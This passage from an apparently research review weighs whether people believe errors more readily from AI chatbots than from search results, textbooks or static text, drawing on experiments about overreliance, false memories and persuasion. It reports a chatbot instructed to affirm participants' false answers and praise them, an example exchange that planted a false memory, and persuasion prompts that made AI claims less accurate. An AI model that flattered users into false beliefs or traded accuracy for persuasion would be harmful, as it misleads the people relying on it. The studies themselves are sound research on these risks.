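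The null result for trust is somewhat more informative. McGrath and colleagues would probably have detected an effect as large as the one on false texts in the Polish experiment, a little under half a standard deviation. But they had only about a 60% chance of detecting an effect of 0.31 standard deviations, the size Anderl and colleagues used to plan their second experiment.

However, McGrath and colleagues tested something different from those two teams. They varied the wording and kept the interface the same. Both groups read fixed text presented as coming from the same "AI-assistant", without chatting with it or knowing the text's actual source. Anderl and colleagues kept the wording constant and changed the interface. The two results are compatible, because ChatGPT's prose may add little to belief in an error even if a chat window adds something. McGrath and colleagues suggest delivering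 the same content in static and interactive forms as a next step.

The texts were also imperfectly matched. ChatGPT wrote its false answers from scratch, whereas each false snippet was a real web passage with one detail changed. A passage written around the wrong answer might be more coherent, but a mostly true passage might seem more reliable. These differences could have hidden or reduced a small effect. In addition, 23% of participants admitted looking for outside information despite instructions not to, and 13% said they already knew answers, although neither group was concentrated in one condition.

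### When only the AI is wrong

A real search returns a page of competing sources, which McGrath and colleagues' participants did not have. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues tested how much this matters in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (2025). They recruited 90 Americans to play the owner of a delivery business and choose the better SUV in each pair, meaning the one with more cargo space for its length. Some looked up the measurements with an ordinary search engine built on Bing, and others used a tool built on OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5, which answered in sentences.

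The first four choices were easy for the AI tool, and people did about equally well with it (95% correct) as with ordinary search (92%). The fifth involved a Toyota 4Runner, for which the tool tended to give the cargo space with the back seats up instead of folded down. On that choice, 93% of the people using ordinary search were right, compared with 47% of those using the AI tool.

The researchers did not plant the wrong figure in the search results, so people using ordinary search may have done better simply because most of them never saw it. The 46-point gap therefore doesn't show that people catch errors more often in search results than in AI answers.

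Of the 51 people who used the AI tool, 27 got a wrong answer from it, and all 27 chose the wrong vehicle. The other 24 got a right answer, and all of them chose correctly. The tool's answer depended partly on how the question was phrased. Most of the people who made a single query and got a wrong answer had pasted in the question as written, while those who got a right answer had tended to reword it. Nobody who got a wrong answer went back to check the figure, even though it was strangely small for the cargo area of a large SUV.

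Everyone who saw the error relied on it. To know whether the AI increased reliance, we would need the rate for people who saw the same wrong number on a web page. They might have copied it just as readily, or they might have noticed a second figure for folded seats on the same page or a different number on the next site.

Spatharioti and colleagues also gave the tool no memory of earlier questions, to keep it similar to a search engine. Their experiment therefore compares a single written answer, rather than a conversation, with a list of links.

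People using the AI tool spent about half as long on each decision as people using ordinary search (1.6 minutes versus 3.4) and made fewer queries. Both groups rated their results about equally reliable (p = .91), so many of the people misled by the tool seem not to have realized it.

A second experiment, with 120 people, suggests that people could have caught the mistake if something had pointed to it. When the tool marked low-confidence numbers in red, 53% chose correctly on the hard comparison, compared with 26% when it marked nothing. When it also marked high-confidence numbers in green, 58% chose correctly. General warnings about errors have mostly failed, both with stories and with chatbots, but a mark on one doubtful number shows people what to check. Two websites that disagree might also show search engine users what to check, although Spatharioti and colleagues did not test this.

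### Videos with the right answer

Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026), in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, ran a larger, more recent experiment, this time with a real chat assistant. They asked 917 people in the US and UK questions about the 2025 Louvre robbery, the Olympic Games and the loss of the Titan submersible. Everyone could watch short news videos containing the answers. Some could also question an assistant built on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which had access to the same videos. For part of this group, the assistant was helpful for two rounds and then gave plausible but false answers in the third.

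People who relied on the false assistant without watching the relevant part of the video got about 20% of their answers right. People who also skipped that part but had no AI scored 29 points higher with short videos and 32 points higher with long ones. Among people who did watch the relevant part, the false assistant reduced accuracy by only 5 to 9 points. Average confidence stayed at around 4.5 out of 5 in all conditions.

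The figures for long videos also allow an estimate of how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones. Without AI, people who skipped the relevant part were right about 50% of the time. A helpful assistant raised this to about 85%, and the false one lowered it to about 17%. If each person either adopted the assistant's answer or did as well as someone without AI, then people adopted about 70% of the right answers and 66% of the wrong ones, so they could barely tell the difference. The estimate is rough because people chose whether to watch, and those who skip a video when they have an assistant may differ from those who skip it without one.

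Some people became suspicious when the assistant gave false answers, but most false answers still went unchecked. For short videos, people asked the assistant and then watched the relevant part on 15.7% of questions with the false assistant, compared with 7.9% with the helpful one. For long videos, the shares were 13.8% and 9.9%.

As in the SUV experiment, nobody received the false answers in the other format. A news presenter who gave the wrong number of thieves at the Louvre would presumably have misled viewers too, and more completely, since they would have had nothing to compare it with. The experiment shows what people lose by asking an unreliable assistant when an accurate source is one click away, but not whether they would have caught the same mistake in a video. Møller and colleagues add that the two helpful rounds had built trust, so the result may not apply to an assistant that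 is unreliable from the start.

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) reviews earlier work with the same gap. In one experiment, people checked claims about as accurately with ChatGPT's explanations as with Wikipedia passages, but did worse when ChatGPT was wrong. In another, people answering medical questions with AI checked other sources less often and scored lower than people without it. Both experiments set wrong AI answers against accurate material.

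Ordinary search is not always accurate either. Yazan and colleagues describe five experiments by Aslett and colleagues (2024), in which people searched online to judge whether news stories were true. Searching made them 18 to 22% more likely to rate false or misleading stories as true, and people with low digital literacy were especially likely to come across unreliable results. Someone checking a fabricated story may find mostly other copies of it. A researcher who uses search as the accurate baseline therefore has to pick questions that search answers well, as Spatharioti and colleagues did. The results will then overstate the advantage of search on questions it answers badly.

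### Trust and learning without planted errors

Other studies let people look things up freely and measured the outcomes. In *Trusting the Search* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2024), 21 people, most of them under 25, looked up health questions with both Google and ChatGPT. They rated the information from ChatGPT as more trustworthy, at 4.05 out of five on average compared with 3.77 for Google (p = .017). They also trusted ChatGPT more as a source (3.58 compared with 3.31).

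The second result seems to conflict with Anderl and colleagues' finding that people trusted encyclopedias more than chatbots, but it comes from a comparison with Google. In interviews, many of Sun and colleagues' participants complained about commercial content in Google's results, a problem encyclopedias don't have. The sample was also very small. Møller and colleagues cite a much larger experiment by Li and Aral (2025), in which a representative sample of Americans trusted AI search less than traditional search. Adding links and citations increased their trust in the AI even when the links were wrong or invented, so although links can help people check an answer, they evidently also reassure people who don't check.

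Sun and colleagues' study does not show how often people catch errors, because participants chose their own queries and the researchers did not control whether the answers were right. If ChatGPT's answers were better than the pages people found through Google, then trusting them more was reasonable. The study's only sign of someone catching an error came from outside the experiment. One participant had looked up references that ChatGPT supplied, found that all of them were wrong, and trusted it less as a result.

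Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*, measured false beliefs directly. They asked 1,147 people in the UK to research political topics such as immigration and climate change. About half used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) and half used an internet search engine. Participants rated their agreement with eight true statements and eight false ones before and after the research. The research increased belief in the true statements relative to the false ones by nearly the same amount in both groups.

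This is good evidence against the fear that chatbots leave people much worse informed about politics than search does. It is weaker evidence that the two are exactly equal. In the researchers' statistical model, research improved discernment by 0.26 units on average, and using a chatbot added 0.02 to this, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. The benefit of using a chatbot could therefore have been about a third smaller than the average benefit of research, or about half larger. Luettgau and colleagues decided in advance to treat differences within 0.05 of zero as negligible, and they argue that the result supports equivalence because their interval encloses that whole range. But equivalence normally requires the interval to fit inside the range, and theirs extends past both ends, so the result leaves the question open.

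Even exactly equal results would not show that people catch errors equally well in both formats. The chatbots may have made fewer errors than the web, but people may have believed each one more readily. To separate the number of errors from how readily people believed them, the researchers would have had to record which false claims each person saw.

The combined result is more useful, though, to someone choosing between a chatbot and a search engine. The chatbots were also slightly faster, averaging 17.9 minutes for two topics, compared with 19.8 for search.

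### The same facts, but shallower learning

Melumad and Yun (2025) held the core facts constant in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*. Across seven experiments with 10,462 people, they compared learning about a topic from an AI summary with learning from web links. Participants then wrote advice on the topic. Those who had read the AI summary felt less invested in their advice, which was sparser and less original. They also reported shallower knowledge, even when the summary came with live web links.

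infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,501 evaluators rated the advice without knowing how the writers had researched it. They found the advice based on AI less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy than the advice based on web search, and were less willing to follow it.

Melumad and Yun think the cause is that a summary spares people from finding and combining sources themselves. Stadler, Bannert and Sailer (2024), in *Cognitive ease at a cost*, found that students who researched a scientific question with a language model put in less mental effort than those using a search engine, and reached less depth. But when Anderl and colleagues gave people finished answers in every format, mental effort was about the same across formats. This suggests that people save effort by not having to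 search, and that the chat window has little to do with it. A printed encyclopedia entry might produce the same shallow learning as a chatbot's summary.

Melumad and Yun's results are about accurate information, so they don't show how shallow learning affects whether people notice or absorb errors. People who compare several pages have more chances to notice that one of them is wrong. But people who engage less with a text may also remember less of it, including its mistakes, and vague advice passes on fewer specific errors. More effort doesn't reliably protect people, since readers with attention to spare still picked up false facts from stories.

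The results may also not apply fully outside the laboratory. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* reports that participants' pay did not depend on the quality of their advice. People with more at stake might go beyond the summary, although the results held for topics that mattered to participants personally.

### A chatbot that errs beside an accurate textbook

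Students are less able than most people to catch errors, because they are using the source to learn what is right. Li, Song and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot for an introductory statistics course in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* and programmed it to make specific factual errors about the topics participants were studying. The 177 participants, a mix of college students and other adults, could question it as they worked through practice problems, and could also use an online textbook and search engines. A button under each answer let them report mistakes, and they earned a small bonus for doing so.

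According to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), learners reported errors only about 15% of the time. When the chatbot gave wrong information, they got 25 to 30% of the related practice problems right, compared with 60 to 66% of the same problems for learners whose chatbot made no errors.

A loss of about 35 percentage points is very large, and it happened even though the correct information was available. That is reason enough for teachers to be cautious about giving beginners an unreliable chatbot. But no group studied from a textbook with the same errors, so the result does not show that the chatbot misled learners more than such a textbook would have.

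If such a group had existed and scored 28%, the whole loss would be due to the content. If it had scored 45%, about half of the loss would be due to the chatbot. Li and colleagues' data fit both cases equally well.

Research on ordinary text makes it plausible that misinformation can have a large effect without a chatbot. In that research, false feedback lowered people's scores by 30 points even on questions they had just answered correctly. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but misinformation alone could explain a 35-point loss among beginners.

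The 15% reporting rate is similarly hard to interpret without a comparison. Readers fixed about half of the false claims in a story that Rapp and colleagues asked them to correct in pencil, a much higher rate. But those claims concerned everyday matters that students nearly always know the truth about, whereas Li and colleagues' participants were learning statistics. Some of these learners may also have noticed a mistake without reporting it, or ignored the answer.

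The reasons learners gave for not checking are only partly about chatbots. Some checked an answer only if it conflicted with what they already believed, which doesn't work for someone who knows little about the subject. A student reading a textbook could do the same. Others assumed that the chatbot knew better than they did, and students presumably assume this about textbooks even more often. A follow-up paper, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), lists overtrust, cognitive overload and a preference for short-term gains as causes of missed errors. All three can occur without a chatbot, though a confident and eloquent one may make overtrust worse.

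The best evidence for an effect specific to the chatbot is that learners who trusted it less reported its errors more often. Trust does seem to matter, but the researchers did not assign people to trust the chatbot more or less, and learners who knew more statistics might have both distrusted it and spotted its mistakes. Li and colleagues also describe their setting as quasi-experimental, so the groups with and without errors may have differed in other ways, although those differences alone are unlikely to explain a gap of 35 points.

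None of these studies planted the same errors in a textbook and a chatbot. Li and colleagues' learners could check the chatbot against an accurate textbook, so a fair comparison would give learners with a faulty textbook an accurate chatbot or some other reliable source. Learners could well catch fewer of the errors in the textbook, because people tend to use textbooks to check other things, and a student who finds that a chatbot disagrees with a textbook will probably blame the chatbot.

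## Does taking part in the conversation add to belief?

People have accepted more false details from live chatbots than from surveys or summaries, but nobody has shown that taking part in the conversation was the cause. In one of the two experiments that found this difference, the chatbot also agreed with people's mistakes and repeated them. Experiments on opinions and conspiracy theories suggest that length and relevance may be the reason. In those experiments, conversations were clearly more persuasive than text that was much shorter or did not address the person's own reasons, but they had little or no advantage over text that was about as long or as relevant.

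### What a live exchange can add

Suppose a man cuts his hand in the garden and asks a chatbot whether he needs a tetanus injection. The chatbot wrongly answers that a clean-looking cut never needs one. He could have read the same mistake in a leaflet, but a chat may strengthen his belief in it because he takes part, because the answers are tailored to him, or because he gets more material.

Participation may make the conclusion feel like his own, because he decides what to ask, describes the cut and perhaps says himself that it looks clean. Tailoring means the replies address his case and any doubts he mentions, whereas a leaflet is written for everyone. Volume means he gets more information and spends longer on it. After four replies he may have read the false rule four times, with a different reason each time.

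A leaflet could supply as much information as a conversation, so volume is part of the content effect. Tailoring does not require a conversation either, since a language model can write a personal message from a form that someone fills in. Only participation requires a live exchange. An experiment could isolate its effect by having a second person read the transcript of someone else's conversation (a yoked transcript), but none of the experiments below did this.

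### Leading questions about a robbery

Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery at a shop. One group took a memory test without being questioned first. The others first answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained a false detail. One of the five asked whether there was a security camera where the robbers dropped off the car, although they had come on foot.

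Some people answered these questions in an online survey. Others answered a scripted chatbot, which asked the same questions one at a time and moved on after each answer. The rest answered a generative chatbot, which asked the same questions but used a language model to comment on each answer. The researchers told both chatbot groups that they were dealing with an AI police chatbot.

The table shows the average share of the five false details that people later remembered as real.

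| Group | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questioning | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Generative chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The misleading questions alone added 10.8 points on the day (the content effect). Moving the same questions into a scripted chat added another 5.2 points, but this was not significant (p = .594). The generated comments added a further 9.6 points (p = .040).

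The comparison between the survey and the scripted chatbot is the best test of the chat layout, and it shows little sign of an effect. The estimate is imprecise, because with about 50 people in each group, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 3 points in favour of the survey to 14 points in favour of the chatbot. The police label also differed between the two groups, so even a clear difference would not have isolated the effect of layout.

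The generative chatbot affirmed false answers because the researchers had instructed it to agree with and reinforce whatever people answered. In one exchange, a participant confirmed that there was a camera where the robbers left the car. The chatbot called this correct, repeated the detail, added that the camera had probably recorded the vehicle and the robbers' faces, and praised the participant's attention. The false detail, the car, was in the premise of the question, so even a reply agreeing that there was no camera could have mentioned the car again.

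The 9.6-point difference therefore reflects the combined effect of generated replies, agreement, praise, repetition and new false details. Agreement may be the most important of these, but everyone in this experiment who got generated replies also got agreement. A survey that displayed the same paragraph after each answer might have misled people just as much.

Chan and colleagues suggest that people were more engaged with the chatbots and so encoded the misinformation more strongly. They cite a significant increase in false memories with both chatbots compared with the survey, but their own test found no significant increase for the scripted chatbot. If engagement with a chat were enough to plant false memories, the scripted chatbot should have produced clearly more of them than the survey.

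After a week, the generative chatbot's lead over the survey had also shrunk, from 14.8 points to 7.6, mostly because false memories rose in the survey group. The standard error of the 7.6-point gap is about 4.5 points, so the gap could be due to chance. By then, the scripted chatbot had no lead over the survey.

### Discussing an article with a misleading chatbot

A second experiment compared a misleading summary and a misleading chatbot more directly. In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) had 180 people read an article. Two groups then read either an honest or a misleading summary of it, two discussed it with either an honest or a misleading chatbot, and a fifth did neither. The misleading summary increased false memories, and the misleading chatbot increased them significantly more.

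This is some of the best evidence that a live chat can add to false belief. Unlike the studies that compared a faulty chatbot with an accurate textbook or video, this study put errors in both sources. The honest chatbot is also a useful control because it can show whether discussion alone muddles people's memory of an article.

If the chatbot repeated the false details more often than the summary did, repetition alone could have raised belief in them (the illusory truth effect). A discussion also tends to take longer than reading a summary. Unless repetition and time were equal in both conditions, the difference could come from greater exposure rather than from participation.

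The groups were also small, with about 36 people in each if the researchers divided them evenly. An experiment of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about two-thirds of a standard deviation. A smaller effect reaches significance only if the measured difference happens to be larger than the true one, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

### Conversation and a 200-word message

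Much larger experiments have compared how live conversations and written messages affect political opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 people in the UK. Most participants talked with a language model instructed to persuade them of a position on a political issue. Some instead read a 200-word persuasive message by the same model. Everyone rated their agreement with the position on a 100-point scale.

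The conversations were more persuasive than the messages, by 41% with GPT-4o and 52% with GPT-4.5 (both p < .001). The messages moved opinion by about 7 points and the conversations by 10 or slightly more.

The extra 3 points or so are well established, but much of that difference could come from the amount of material people received. The conversations lasted an average of seven turns and nine minutes, while most people can read 200 words in about a minute. The researchers also counted the checkable claims the models made. Across persuasion strategies, each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion.

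At that rate, a conversation would need 10 to 12 more claims than the message to account for the whole gap. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to rely on information, but fewer than 10 when told to use other strategies. The number of claims could explain the whole gap in some conversations but probably not in all. The rate is only a correlation, so strategies that produced more claims may have been more persuasive for other reasons too.

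In a later series of experiments, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with champion debaters. The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took a minute and a half over each, while the AI averaged 294 words and replied almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to about the debaters' length and speed, its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points (95% interval 2.8 to 5.5) and its lead over the debaters disappeared.

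People exchanged about as many turns with the restricted AI (6.4) as with the unrestricted one (6.5), but they got far less information and changed their minds less. This is good evidence that the amount of information matters, although the slower replies may have contributed. The restricted AI still had about 70% of the unrestricted one's effect with less than a fifth of the words. Some of that effect could come from participation or tailoring, but a well-chosen message of the same length might have done equally well, and the study did not test one.

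### Experiments that found no clear advantage

In *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, Havin and Kleinman (2025) compared persuasion through live conversation and static text in Hebrew. They asked 200 people five yes-or-no questions about Israeli policy, such as whether to tax foods high in saturated fat. One group discussed all five with a GPT-4 chatbot on the messaging app Telegram, and another read a language model's paragraph on each question. Two other groups did the same, one with human partners and the other with paragraphs written by people. Everyone then answered the questions again.

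People changed 19.2% of their answers after chatting with the bot and 18.4% after reading its paragraphs. Havin and Kleinman report a Bayes factor of 13.41, which they interpret as strong evidence that the two formats had the same effect. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. If the alternative to "no difference" consists mostly of large effects, the Bayes factor can favour "no difference" even though a modest effect remains possible.

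With 250 answers in each group, the true difference could be anywhere from about 6 points in favour of the paragraphs to 8 points in favour of the chat. A 41% advantage for the chat, as with GPT-4o in the UK, would be about 7.5 points, which is just inside that range, so the two results are compatible.

Counting changed answers may also have hidden some persuasion. The researchers gave the bot randomly chosen opinions, so people often agreed with it from the start, and changing an answer could mean moving away from its view. Initial disagreement prompted changes most often in live conversations and with the bot. People who read the bot's paragraphs sometimes changed their answers even when they had agreed with it at first. So the chat and reading groups may have changed about as many answers for partly different reasons, and more of the chat group's changes may have been towards the bot's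 opinion.

Argyle (2025) also found that interaction added little to persuasion. Four types of AI persuasion all shifted political attitudes, but targeting the message to the person or having them interact with the AI was not much more persuasive than a single generic message.

In *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince*, Alavi, Wang and colleagues (2026) controlled the facts more tightly. They built an essay, a chatbot and a text-based game from five arguments for recycling and five for public transport, each with a supporting fact. Software tracked which facts had come up in the chat or game, and people could not finish until they had seen all five.

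Of the 14 people in the chat group, 79% said the topic had become more important to them, compared with 29% of the 14 who read the essay (p = .012). The groups differed much less on the other outcomes. After the chat, 69% said they believed more strongly that the action was effective, compared with 57% after the essay, a difference of about one person. Intention to act rose equally often in both groups, and average trust in the information was 3.64 out of 5 for the chat and 3.50 for the essay.

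The chatbot in this experiment asked for participation, which an essay cannot do in the same way. In one conversation, it told a participant that commuters save $10,000 a year by using public transport, then asked what they would do with the money. The participant planned to buy a laptop and a phone. Imagining the purchase could well make the topic feel more important without making the figure more believable, which would fit the results.

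But with 43 participants, the experiment was too small to detect modest effects on belief or trust. The outcomes were also mostly self-reported, and participants were poor judges of what they had learned. The game players reported learning less than the essay readers did, yet scored higher on a quiz the next day.

### Health advice with similar reading time

Two health trials made the comparison with static text fairer by setting a minimum time for every format. In *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2025) recruited 915 Americans aged 45 to 75 who had never been screened for colorectal cancer. GPT-4.1 either wrote each person a single message based on their age, gender and other details, or talked with them in the style of a counsellor. Both groups had to spend at least three minutes reading the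 message or talking with the AI.

Compared with no message, the conversation with the chatbot raised people's intention to take a stool test by 13.8 points out of 100, and the single message raised it by 12.9. For colonoscopy, the single message did slightly better. Neither difference between the formats was significant, even though people spent an average of three minutes longer with the chatbot. A small advantage for either format is possible, because the results did not meet the study's standard for calling them equivalent.

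*Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025) reports the second trial. The researchers recruited 1,297 parents whose children had not been, or might not have been, vaccinated against human papillomavirus, a cause of cervical cancer. Some parents read about 600 words of official health material. Others talked with one of two GPT-4o chatbots, which were given the parent's main reason for not vaccinating. One chatbot used its normal style and the other kept its replies to three sentences.

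| Format | Average words from the source | Increase in intention (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Official material | 589 to 680, depending on country | 0.53 |
| Chatbot, normal style | 821 | 0.48 |
| Chatbot, short replies | 373 | 0.33 |

People could take part in a conversation with the chatbots and get tailored replies, and the chatbot with the normal style also gave them more text, but neither chatbot did better than a generic public leaflet. After 45 days, only the leaflet still had a measurable effect. This is a strong argument against assuming that conversation is always more persuasive. It does not show that conversation adds nothing, because the official leaflet may have contained better arguments than GPT-4o's replies.

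### Correcting conspiracy theories

Experiments on correcting false beliefs best separate the effects of tailoring from those of dialogue. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. A language model summarised each belief in a statement, and participants rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that it was true.

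In one experiment, 903 people were split into three groups. The first had a dialogue in which GPT-5.2 argued against the theory, the second received a single message from the same model addressing what they had written, and the third had a chat about something unrelated.

| Format | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Dialogue about the theory | 14.6 points |
| Single tailored message | 11.8 points |
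| Dialogue about something else | 1.4 points |

After adjusting for starting beliefs, Costello and colleagues estimate that the single message had 79% of the dialogue's effect (95% interval 58% to 101%). The dialogue's additional effect was not quite significant (p = .081). The further exchanges could therefore have contributed anywhere from nothing to about two-fifths of the total effect, but they were not the main reason people changed their minds.

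Even people who received a single message had taken some part in the conversation, because everyone had first written out the theory and their reasons for believing it. Writing this may have made them think harder about the reply, and a person who had written nothing might have responded less to the same message. The comparison therefore shows what continuing the conversation adds.

In their other experiment, with 1,290 people, the researchers changed the AI's instructions. Asking for short replies cut the dialogue from 1,226 words to 588 and from about 26 claims to 18. Belief fell by 13.8 points with the short replies and 10.9 with the usual ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the researchers told the AI to persuade without facts or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points. People in that group still had a live, responsive conversation, so taking part and getting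 a chatbot's attention had little effect without evidence.

This seems to conflict with the finding that each extra claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion on political issues. Losing eight or nine claims should then have reduced persuasion by about 2.6 points, but the interval for the short replies includes reductions of only up to about 1.5. Extra claims may matter less once people have heard the strongest evidence. That would also fit the experiment with the debaters, in which the restricted AI had only about 330 words per conversation.

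### A fact list that did very little

Costello, Rabb and colleagues compared dialogue with a generic text in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026). They ran one experiment soon after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and another soon after the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The analyses cover 472 people in the first experiment and 1,042 in the second, all of whom believed a conspiracy theory about the event. One group talked with Google's Gemini, which argued against their theory for at least five rounds. A second group read a fact-checked list of 15 facts with citations, and a third debated with Gemini whether cats or dogs make better companions.

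The dialogue reduced people's belief in their own theories by 5.60 points more than the fact list did for Trump, and by 6.48 points more for Kirk. The difference between the dialogue and the debate about pets was only slightly larger, at 6.95 and 7.48 points. The fact list therefore reduced belief by only about 1 point more than the debate about pets did.

The dialogue and the list differed in content as well as format, so the dialogue's large advantage may not be due to conversation alone. Gemini could respond to the particular reason someone suspected a cover-up, which a list of facts about a shooting may not address. It also made arguments that weren't in the list, such as that a lack of information isn't evidence of a plot.

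More people also dropped out of the dialogue. In the Trump experiment, 32 people quit it, compared with 3 in the pets debate and none in the list group. The researchers cautiously counted these people as not having changed their beliefs. Under more pessimistic assumptions, the dialogue's advantage over the list was no longer certain in the Trump experiment but remained in the Kirk experiment.

### The same rumours in an article and a chat

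Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, matched the content more closely. Just before the 2024 US election, they tested prebunking, which gives people information to prepare them for false rumours, on 5,432 registered voters. The rumours included claims that large numbers of non-citizens were voting. Some voters read articles written by GPT-4o, and others had a structured chat with it based on the same articles. Control groups read about or discussed unrelated election topics. Everyone then read real articles spreading the rumours and rated how far they agreed with them, from 0 to 10.

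Linegar and colleagues report that prebunking articles worked about as well as prebunking chats. Across the two formats, prebunking reduced agreement by 0.32 points on average. When the content was matched, conversation seems to have had no large advantage.

However, the researchers assigned about 90% of voters to chats and only 624 to articles. The standard error of the average effect implies that the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the two formats only if their effects differed by about 0.5 points, which is more than the average effect itself. The chat could therefore have been considerably better or worse than the article without the experiment detecting it.

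A much smaller experiment suggests that a chatbot's replies can help people resist misinformation more than active participation alone. In *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation*, Szabó, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 65 people prepare for false health claims by reading an essay, by researching and writing their own counterarguments, or by developing counterarguments with a chatbot. Each person tried different methods on different topics. The chatbot gave more protection than reading or writing, after the researchers adjusted for how susceptible people were without preparation.

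Writing takes at least as much effort from the user as chatting does, so participation alone is unlikely to explain why the chatbot had a larger effect than writing. The chatbot's questions may have led people to better arguments than they found on their own. This would be a benefit of tailored replies, but the researchers designed this chatbot to make people think critically, and one that simply answers questions might not provide the same benefit.

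### Do volume and tailoring explain the disagreement?

The comparisons with static text fit together better once we consider what the text contained.

| Experiment | How the text differed from the chat | Advantage of the chat |
|---|---|---|
| UK political issues, Hackenburg and colleagues | 200 words, against a nine-minute chat | About 3 points, clear |
| Israeli policy, Havin and Kleinman | One paragraph per question, against an open discussion | 0.8 points, imprecise |
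| Cancer screening, Sehgal and colleagues | Also tailored, but three minutes shorter | None detected |
| HPV vaccine, Sehgal and colleagues | Similar length, but not tailored | None |
| Conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues | One tailored message, against several replies | About 3 points, uncertain |
| Assassinations, Costello and colleagues | A generic list of facts, against tailored arguments | About 6 points, clear |
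| Election rumours, Linegar and colleagues | Same core content | None detected, imprecise |

Chats had a clear advantage over text in two of these experiments. In one, the text was much shorter than the chat, and in the other, it was not tailored to what people believed. Where the researchers used a tailored message or a text of similar length, the advantage was small, uncertain or absent. Differences in length and tailoring could therefore explain most of the disagreement between the experiments, even if taking part has no effect of its own.

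This explanation is incomplete. In the Israeli experiment, the paragraphs changed as many answers as the discussions did, although they were probably shorter and weren't written for a particular reader. That result is too imprecise to count heavily against the explanation. Argyle's generic message also did about as well as interaction, but policy arguments may suit most readers without much tailoring. Conspiracy beliefs are more personal, because two people can believe the same theory for entirely different reasons.

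In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that giving the AI information about the user added only 0.43 points to persuasion on average and never more than 1 point. Knowing more about people beforehand therefore adds little. The result leaves open how much a chatbot gains by answering people's objections, because the comparisons were all between conversations, and even a chatbot with no advance information could tailor its replies to what the user typed.

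No single experiment has varied participation, tailoring and volume separately. The evidence is strongest for relevant information, because taking the facts out of a conversation removed most of its effect, and weakest for participation, which no experiment has isolated.

### From opinions and corrections to factual errors

Accepting a wrong answer differs from changing an opinion. Someone asking a chatbot who invented a device often has no existing view, and so no objections for the chatbot to answer. Tailored replies may then matter less than they do for someone who has believed a conspiracy theory for years. Much of what makes conversation persuasive about politics could therefore be irrelevant to simple factual questions.

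The systems also have different aims. In the persuasion experiments, researchers instructed the AI to change people's minds, whereas a chatbot that gives the wrong date for a treaty usually isn't arguing for it and may state it only once. The results apply more directly when a user doubts an error and the chatbot defends it, because each reply could add another plausible reason to believe something false.

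Corrective experiments have a further limitation. The AI in them argued for true claims, so it could cite real evidence, whereas a chatbot defending an error would have to invent or misuse evidence. This may not hinder a chatbot much, since Hackenburg and colleagues found in their 2025 experiments that the methods that made AI more persuasive also made its claims less accurate. An AI instructed to correct people can also introduce errors. In 34 conversations in the Kirk experiment, Gemini wrongly said that Kirk had not been murdered.

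None of the persuasion experiments measured discernment, so a successful conversation might have made people more accepting of whatever the AI said, true or false. In the conspiracy experiments, accepting the AI's claims usually made people more accurate, but the same willingness would do harm if the claims were wrong.

The false-memory experiments are closer to overreliance because they planted specific errors and measured whether people came to believe them. They also found the clearest sign that conversation has an effect beyond that of static text. But people in those experiments had seen the video or read the article themselves, so they could check the chatbot's claims against their own memories. A person asking about an unfamiliar subject has nothing comparable to check against and may fully believe an error from either a chatbot or static text, which would leave less room for conversation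 to add to belief.

Users also often ask a chatbot one factual question, read the answer and leave. This is close to the single tailored message in the conspiracy experiments, with almost none of the participation or extra text of a long exchange. If live dialogue makes errors more believable, the risk should be greatest in long conversations about a diagnosis, a legal dispute or a disputed event, where the user keeps adding details and the chatbot keeps building on the same mistake.

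## Does fluent, confident or long wording add to belief?

When a person asks a chatbot only one question, the chat format adds little besides the wording of the answer. When the wording is confident, people are more likely to believe the answer and less likely to report mistakes in it. Longer explanations also raise belief, though partly because they contain more reasons. There is less evidence that ease of reading has a separate effect. None of these features explains why people would believe a chat more than an article, because an article can be just as fluent, confident and long.

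Suppose a chatbot wrongly says that rhubarb leaves are safe to eat once cooked. A clear sentence would be easier to take in than a tangled one, which is a difference in processing fluency. The chatbot could call the leaves "safe" or "probably safe", which is a difference in expressed certainty. It could also stop there or add three paragraphs claiming that heat breaks down the poison.

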